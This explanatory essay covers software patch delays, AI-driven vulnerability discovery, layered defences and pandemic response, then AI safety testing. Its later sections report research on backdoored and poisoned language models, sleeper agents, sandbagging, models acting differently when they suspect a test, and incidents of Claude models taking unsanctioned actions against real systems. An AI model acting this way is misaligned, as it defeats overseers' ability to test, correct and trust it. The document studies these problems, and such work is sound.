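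Nuclear weapons show how much these influences can achieve together. Ten states have built them in about 80 years (South Africa later dismantled its own), or less than a 0.1% chance per state per year. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation, and Nielsen notes that the non-proliferation treaty controls the distribution of plutonium oxide. Partial restraint still helped, because each additional nuclear state adds to the danger. It would help much less against a pathogen that could spread around the world from a single release.

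## From finding a danger to being protected from it

In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the malware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Nobody disputed that the flaw was dangerous, and the patch was free, but many computers still didn't have it installed.

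After a developer releases a patch for a software flaw, defenders need to install it before attackers strike. The time to exploit is how long attackers take to start using the flaw after the release, and the time to protect is how long a defender takes to install the patch. A computer is exposed whenever the time to protect is longer, even if its owner knew about the danger and meant to act.

### How fast each side moves

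In 2018, attackers began exploiting a software flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average had fallen to −1 day, meaning that attacks began before there was a patch to install. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who works for Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, puts the average at about −7 days for 2025.

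The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower it a lot. For example, if attackers first exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is −7 days, even though defenders had time to patch nine of the ten.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a less alarming picture. VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Of the flaws it listed in the first half of 2026, 23.43% had evidence of attacks on or before the day they were published, down from 28.93% in 2025. Defenders therefore usually get some warning, but less than they used to, since the median time from publication to listing fell from 120 days to 80.

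Many software installations stay unpatched for weeks after a flaw is known to be exploited. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35% of affected installations were still unpatched 28 days after CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% looked likely to stay unpatched.

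The median time from detecting one of these flaws to fixing it held steady at nine days, and organisations fixed more than in any earlier year. But the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells automated patching, but the figures do suggest that people can't close the gap just by working faster.

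The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, and the time to fix them fully rose from 32 days to 43. By Little's law, the number of flaws open at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each stays open, so that number roughly doubled (1.5 × 43 ÷ 32 ≈ 2.0).

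CISA now wants government agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, according to VulnCheck. Even perfect patching would stop only some attacks. In 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers got in by exploiting a flaw. Verizon found a similar share, 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Most of the other intruders tricked an employee, used a stolen password or used access gained in an earlier break-in.

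### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Bengio and colleagues report that the systems found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%, or about four-fifths of those they found. The contest did not include the later steps of persuading volunteers to review the patches and hospitals to install them.

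The gap is much wider outside contests. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software. By July they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Only 93,450 flaws were added to the main public catalogue in 2026 by early November, so many of the flaws found through Glasswing must be unpublished.

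The number of publicly recorded flaws is also rising fast. The US national database recorded 45,207 by late July 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, itself a record year (Carrier Management, 2026). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer.

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows the status of its findings as of November 2.

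| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic reported 3,225 of these flaws without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Many reports were also recent, and a patch can take months. But the share was no higher than in the spring, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported patches for 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

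Critics think even these figures are too favorable. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the dashboard's number. The ledger omits most details about each flaw until a deadline has passed, which may explain part of the difference.

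VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many programs use, rejected 19 of Anthropic's 34 published reports. They accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Someone still had to spend time on each rejected report. According to the Center for Internet Security, such backlogs have already closed some bug-reporting programmes, including curl's.

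Organisations that own their code and pay people to fix it do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. So the delay seems to come more from a shortage of people with the time and authority to make changes than from any difficulty in writing patches.

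AI can write patches too, but someone still has to check them, because research cited by The Hacker News shows that they can introduce new security risks.

### Have attackers taken advantage?

Attackers can use the same tools. A reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in software used by more than 40,000 websites (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). OpenAI built a system that reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and turned 948 of them into working attacks in a 30-hour run, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per attack. These attacks give full control of a machine to someone who already has limited access to it, so an intruder would first need to gain that access another way.

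Criminals have started doing this too. The Next Web reports that Google discovered an attack a criminal group had developed with AI, and stopped the group before it could use the attack widely.

So far, though, the surge in newly found flaws hasn't led to a similar rise in quick attacks. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, according to VulnCheck. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who keeps that count, thinks AI currently helps defenders more than attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

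That seems a fair reading of the evidence for early 2026. But evidence of an attack often turns up months later, and models have improved a lot since June. Attackers may also have had little need for new flaws while many old ones remained unpatched.

### Why small organisations lag

Installing a patch can do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals and airlines had to cancel appointments and flights. Careful organisations therefore test an update before installing it everywhere, and may have to wait for a night when they can switch a system off. Some equipment, such as an old hospital scanner, runs software that its maker no longer updates.

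Much of this work takes about as long for a small organisation as for a large one. Suppose that reading about, testing and installing a month's urgent patches takes 80 hours of skilled work. A bank with 500 security staff could easily spare the time, but a small school or dental practice may not employ anyone who can do it. It would also be spending those 80 hours on far fewer computers, and it may not know which of them contain the affected software.

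A minority of organisations patch likely targets before CISA confirms that attackers are using them. They fixed 63.7 million cases in advance in 2025, 30% more than the year before, according to Abbasi. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed in advance fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Small organisations benefit when a large developer finds a flaw, because they get the patch for free. Finding a flaw is a best-shot task, meaning one capable developer can do it for everyone, but each organisation has to install the patch itself or pay a supplier to do it.

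### Why more searching can favour attack, then defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance between offence and defence can change just because both sides spend more, although people often describe it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. For example, if a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go round it. If both sides double their spending, the wall can cover the whole border, and the defender is far better off.

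A simplified version of their argument works for software. Suppose a program has V flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently with equal effort. Let x be the average number of times that a search of this size would come across any given flaw. If the discoveries are random, each side misses a given flaw with probability e⁻ˣ and finds it with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not, so the expected number of usable flaws is

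V(1 − e⁻ˣ)e⁻ˣ

If each side finds a share f of the flaws, this equals V × f × (1 − f), which is largest when f is one half, or when x is about 0.69. The attacker then holds a quarter of all the flaws.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model, a side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left, so a side with effort x finds a share x of the flaws. The table compares the two models for a program with 100 flaws.

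| Effort on each side (x) | Flaws only the attacker holds, simplified model | Flaws only the attacker holds, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.69 | 25 | 21 |
| 1 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

In both models, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found peaks at 25. It rises at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, then falls as the defender finds most of them. The models differ near the end of the search. In the simplified version, the last flaws are hard to find, and it takes an effort of about 4.6 to leave the attacker with fewer than one on average. In Anderson's example of a million bugs, the defender's effort was only 0.01 a year, well within the range where more searching helps attackers.

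The advantage would shift further towards defenders if both sides tended to find the same flaws, as they might if they used similar AI models. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap helps the defender. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, but this is little evidence of what other people would find. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's own.

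In both models, defenders also fix every flaw as soon as they find it. If they fix only a share m of what they find, the attacker holds V × f × (1 − mf) flaws. With 100 flaws and x = 3, the attacker holds 5 if defenders fix everything they find and 84 if they fix 12%. If m is below one half, more searching by both sides always leaves the attacker with more flaws. The 12% on Anthropic's dashboard should rise as maintainers work through their reports, so the 84 shows the effect of slow patching and is not a forecast.

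The result changes again if new code adds r flaws a year. Suppose each side finds any given flaw at an average rate of s per year. Either side may find an undiscovered flaw, so each is found at a rate of 2s, and the number of undiscovered flaws settles at r/(2s). The attacker finds r/2 of these a year. The defender later finds and fixes each of those at a rate of s, so the number known only to the attacker also settles at r/(2s).

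With 100 new flaws a year and s = 3, the attacker always has about 17 of them. Doubling the search on both sides halves this number, but if AI also leads people to write twice as much equally flawed code, it returns to about 17. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expect defence to win decisively only if defenders find most of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

Nobody knows where real software lies on the curve. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with a Claude model two versions earlier, which suggests that even a heavily tested browser still had many undiscovered flaws. Code with a formal proof against a type of flaw is already at the far end of the curve for that type.

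In some contests, more spending on both sides never starts to favour the defender. In one model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of success and every missile that gets past hits the ship, 10 missiles produce 2 hits on average and 100 produce 20. The ship takes more hits as both sides spend more, because a fifth of the missiles still get through on average.

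### Do attackers need to succeed only once?

An attacker needs to succeed only once, but may have to get past several defences to do so. An intruder who steals a password may still face a second login check, an account with few permissions and software that watches for odd behaviour. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates how much these layers help when AI lets attackers make huge numbers of varied attempts.

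Let p be the chance that one layer fails to stop an attack, n the number of layers and N the number of attacks. If everything is independent, one attack gets through all the layers with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of the N attacks gets through is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Lohn considers fairly weak layers of defense that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them let through about one attack in 4,600, so the chance of a breach from five attacks is about 0.001. Ten layers would almost certainly fail against 5 million attacks, but 27 layers would bring the chance back to about 0.001. Each layer multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 0.43, so the attacker has to make a million times as many attempts to cancel out 17 extra layers.

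The saying that an attacker has to succeed only once is a poor guide to systems with several layers of defense, though it better fits a website with one exposed flaw and no other defenses.

Real layers often share weaknesses, and then the formula gives far too low a chance of a breach. An attacker who steals an administrator's password, for example, may be able to switch off the monitoring and open the backups. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has a weakness that opens every layer. If it does, one of the millions of attackers will probably find it, so the chance of a breach can't fall much below 1% however many layers the owner adds. That is ten times the 0.001 in Lohn's example. Twenty-seven independent defences would also be expensive, and Lohn notes that each one may annoy users or slow down their work.

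Attackers can also learn. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer stops an attacker once and never again, so 27 layers last for only about 54 attempts. Layers are then useful mainly because each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker, throw them out and repair the damage, and the defender needs to succeed only once.

Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers of defense, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that anyone gets through all 15 layers is below 5%. With 30 layers, it falls below one in ten million. But if the defender had only a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, a breach of the 15 layers would be practically certain, since each attacker alone would have about a 6% chance of getting through.

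Detection is often slow. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher. For espionage the median was 122 days. When criminals break in and pass their access to a second group, the median time between the two steps is now 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

### Outbreaks and vaccines

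Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work. Defending against these attacks is also a race, since somebody has to detect an outbreak, design a defence and get it to people before the pathogen reaches them. But vaccines are harder to distribute than software patches, because every dose has to be made, kept cold and injected, while a developer can copy a patch for almost nothing.

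Detection alone can take months. The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus the following March. The epidemic went on to kill more than 11,000 people.

More testing gives earlier warning, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a programme tests a random 1 in 1,000 infected people and always recognises the pathogen. By the rule of three, it has a 95% chance of detecting the outbreak by the time about 3,000 people have been infected. With ten times as much testing, that number falls to about 300. If infections double every week, the warning comes a little over three weeks earlier (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3).

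Designing a vaccine can be the quickest part of producing it. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial on December 8, 332 days after the sequence appeared. By then the official worldwide death toll was about 1.5 million. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, even though the whole process was much faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease.

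Distribution took longer still. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. As with software in small organisations, a defence existed but had not reached many of the people who needed it.

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, set a goal of having vaccines ready for use within 100 days. That would save most of a year, but an epidemic can still grow a lot in 100 days. If 300 people are infected at the start and the number doubles every week, about 6 million are infected by day 100. If masks, cleaner air and isolation slow the doubling time to four weeks, the figure is about 3,600. These measures can start before anyone knows which pathogen is spreading, and they slow the epidemic while a vaccine is developed.

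Biology gives defenders some advantages. No one aims a natural virus at chosen victims or adapts it to get around a vaccine, and people who recover usually have some immunity. Vaccinating part of a population also protects others, whereas patching one computer only slightly protects unpatched ones. But an engineered pathogen might be made to avoid existing immunity, and whoever released it could do so in several cities at once, leaving less time for all the steps above.

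### Has the balance changed in the past?

Maxwell Tabarrok's 2023 essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues that people have often expected a new technology to give attackers a lasting advantage, and have mostly been wrong. Weapons have become far more powerful over the past six centuries, but the rate of death in war shows no clear upward trend. One likely reason is that both sides usually get the new technology. The recent figures for software also fit the essay's argument, since quick attacks hardly changed in number while published flaws roughly doubled.

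The record is a good reason to doubt predictions that the next tool will put defenders permanently behind. It is weaker evidence that the balance between attack and defence stays the same, because a shift can last for decades and do great harm without leaving a trend over six centuries. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the common view that machine guns and barbed wire moved the balance strongly towards defence before the First World War. European governments failed to see this and sent millions of soldiers into attacks that had little chance of success.

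Death rates also depend on how often people choose to fight. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, largely because states fear retaliation. The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter someone who could attack anonymously or didn't mind dying.

In medicine, the balance has shifted greatly in the defender's favour. Pneumonia, tuberculosis and intestinal infections were the leading causes of death in the United States in 1900, and clean water, vaccines and antibiotics have since made such deaths far less common. This counts against the claims that the balance rarely shifts and that technology mainly helps attackers. But the change took a century of public spending, mostly against natural diseases, which nobody was designing to get past the defences.

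A long record is weakest as evidence about very rare disasters. By the rule of three, 600 years without a war or attack that destroyed civilisation are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 0.5%, or about 39% over a century. That limit assumes the chance has stayed the same, but for most of those 600 years nobody had nuclear weapons or could engineer a virus.

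## Testing AI models for dangers

An AI model can help people create hazards or find them, and it can also be a hazard itself. A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts them until the model predicts text well and gives answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The developers choose the data and the grading, but nobody specifies what the model will be able to do. OpenAI removed non-English web pages from the training data of GPT-2, its 2019 model. The filter missed about 10 megabytes of French, and GPT-2 still learned to translate some French into English.

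Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for dangerous habits, such as lying about unfinished work. As with software flaws, it is much easier to show that a model has one of these than that it has none. Testers have to rely mostly on trials, because a formal proof requires an exact specification, and nobody has written one for "is honest" or "never helps a terrorist".

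### Results depend on effort

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. They can reword the question, give the model a web browser, let it reason for longer or train it briefly on similar tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most such improvements raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. The additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A low score on a quick test is therefore weak evidence about what a determined user could get the same model to do a year later.

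Testers can also miss a dangerous capability because they make fewer attempts than users do. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. A tester who tries five times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), while a user who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help the user most when success is easy to recognise, as when a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. They help less when it is hard to recognise, since a novice with 200 different laboratory plans would still have to work out which one was right.

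Detecting dangerous behaviour can take a lot of effort even when the evidence has already been recorded. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth because it overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

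Few companies could search more thoroughly than that. The result still depends on the filter picking out the right transcripts and on Claude judging other Claude models correctly.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it had reserved for models able to give people with basic technical training substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could not clearly rule it out, although it had done so for every earlier model. The safeguards included automatic filters that check questions and answers for dangerous weapons information, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

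A rule like Anthropic's reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring safeguards when tests are inconclusive. A company that waits for proof of danger will release the model without them. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent, also without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Later evidence suggests that Anthropic's decision may have been a false alarm, at least for novices. Active Site's laboratory trial used the Claude 4 models without these filters and found no clear benefit to novices, though it was too small to rule one out.

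The decision looks reasonable either way because the precaution had fairly minor drawbacks. Anthropic could keep selling Opus 4. The main drawbacks were the extra computation and the legitimate questions that the filters blocked. Blocked questions were also a problem for the biosecurity researchers who tested models for screening DNA customers. A rule that requires precautions whenever a company can't rule out a danger would be much harder to follow if the only available precaution were to withdraw the model, because tests will probably never rule out every serious danger from a very capable model.

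### Planting a fault and finding it

Someone can also put a fault into a model on purpose. One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many malicious documents an attacker would have to get into a model's training data to plant one. The backdoor in their main experiments was harmless and made the model produce gibberish.

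Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only about 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data.

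Finding the 250 poisoned documents would take far more work than writing them. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, that would be 260 million documents, of which about one in a million was poisoned. Someone reading documents at random would need to read about 3.1 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, that would take about 26 working years, and the reader would still have to recognise the document as malicious.

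False alarms are much less of a problem for AI developers than for companies that screen DNA orders, because developers can discard a suspicious document without investigating it. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The developer loses 2.6 million clean documents out of 260 million, which should do the model little harm, and the attacker has to plant 5,000 documents to get 250 through.

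The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more harmful backdoor in a leading model. Producing gibberish on cue is simple, the largest model tested was small by current standards, and later training might weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

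Developers can also cause broad faults by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

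The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. These models did not develop the same hostility, so it apparently depended on the deception implied by the original examples. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, it gave bad answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked hundreds of questions and seen nothing wrong.

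OpenAI researchers studied the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, fewer than had caused the fault, restored good behaviour. But someone has to know that a repair is needed, and repairs don't always work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, and standard safety training failed to remove them. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Training corrects what a model does during training, so behaviour that doesn't appear then may survive.

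### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, considers a client who pays a dishonest company to train a model. It proves that the company can add a backdoor to any model so that a tester who only enters inputs and looks at the outputs cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the honest version.

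The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and websites use them to prove their identity. The backdoor responds only to an input that carries a valid signature, so finding such an input would be as hard as forging a signature. Cryptographers have not proved that secure signatures exist, but much of online commerce relies on them.

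Someone who could read the model's code might notice the added part, so Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a client who has the complete model and its training data. These results cover only particular simple kinds of machine learning and need stronger assumptions. One result assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve, which is true if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The results don't show that such a backdoor fits inside a modern language model, and they don't apply to accidental faults.

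A client may be able to remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for some problems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The idea is easiest to see with a model that is supposed to calculate a linear function f, one for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose the inputs are whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. To find f(x), the client picks a random number r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

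f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model never receives x, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. Both numbers it receives are random and will rarely activate a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each subtraction is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the client repeats the procedure 11 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below 1 in 30 million.

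The method works only because the client knows a rule that the correct answers must follow. The 2024 paper extends it to functions close to polynomials and to some others with a simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows such a rule for good answers to questions in English, so the method can't yet clean a chatbot. But it does show that defenders can sometimes clean a model without finding what is wrong with it.

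### Blind audits

Researchers have measured how well auditors find more ordinary hidden faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automatic grader that scored its answers. For instance, the grader supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know about this objective then tried to discover it.

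Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent. In December, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reported a different kind of contest. A "red team" prepared ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a "blue team" had to identify which ones did.

| Audit | Access | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025, three human teams | The model's weights and training data | All three found the objective |
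| March 2025, one human team | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it |
| July 2025, AI agent | Conversations and a tool for examining the model's internal activity | Found it in 13% of single runs, or 42% when it pooled many runs |
| December 2025, one human team | Questions, internal activity and further training | Could not reliably tell which models were underperforming |

The first audit suggests that access matters a great deal, though it involved only four teams. Developers have the weights and the training data, while customers and most outside researchers can only send the model prompts. The December result shows that access isn't always enough.

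Ten models are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A team guessing at random between two equally likely answers would get at least eight of ten right about 5% of the time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* does not claim to offer quantitative guarantees, and it warns that several methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming.

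Further training was the most useful tool in that audit. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to make the underperforming models show their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. As with the theorem on removing backdoors, correcting the fault was easier than establishing whether it was there.

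Real auditors have a harder job in one respect than the teams in March, who knew that the model had a hidden objective and could keep looking until they found it. A developer who finds nothing in a new model doesn't know whether to keep looking.

Looking inside a model can also work very well. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of the models with planted backdoors. Using a simple statistical measure, they could usually detect when a model was about to misbehave. Given one case of misbehaviour and one normal case, the measure ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers caution that faults they planted may be easier to spot than those that arise naturally.

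### Models that recognise tests

A test shows how a model behaves in ordinary use only if the model behaves similarly during the test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

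In the worst case, this would make most clean results uninformative. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, but treats 96% of them as possible tests and always behaves well in those cases. Only the other 40 resemble real use, so by the rule of three the failure rate in real use could be as high as 7.5%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 counted.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, though. In Anthropic's own measurements, discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an AI judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If the other 57% of tests are fully informative, the limit in the example is about 0.5%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the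 awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, which is what readers of the safety results most need to know.

In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With the added sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 went from cheating in 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single task, which peralice chose because it seemed the most revealing, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

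OpenAI found the opposite effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the score the other way. So a model's guess about what a test is for may matter more than whether it recognises the test.

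These results don't necessarily conflict, since the models and tasks were different and the sentence that peralice added hinted at the test's purpose. Together they suggest that test scores can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a developer can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, works better, but only for behaviour common enough to show up there.

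A model's bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI security test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

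Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from models detecting that they were being tested. If both organisations can study the same models and still disagree, outsiders probably should not treat the improvement as settled.

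Developers also monitor models after release, usually by having another AI review what a model does and the reasoning it writes down. This monitoring matters more because tests before release are unreliable. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Monitoring is therefore getting harder at the same time as testing, though each was supposed to make up for the other's gaps.

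### When models outgrow their tests

Testers also have to keep producing harder tests. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test set, few of which were very long.

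METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest time horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The growth rate is therefore better established than the horizons themselves, which testers need in order to tell whether a model has crossed a fixed danger line.

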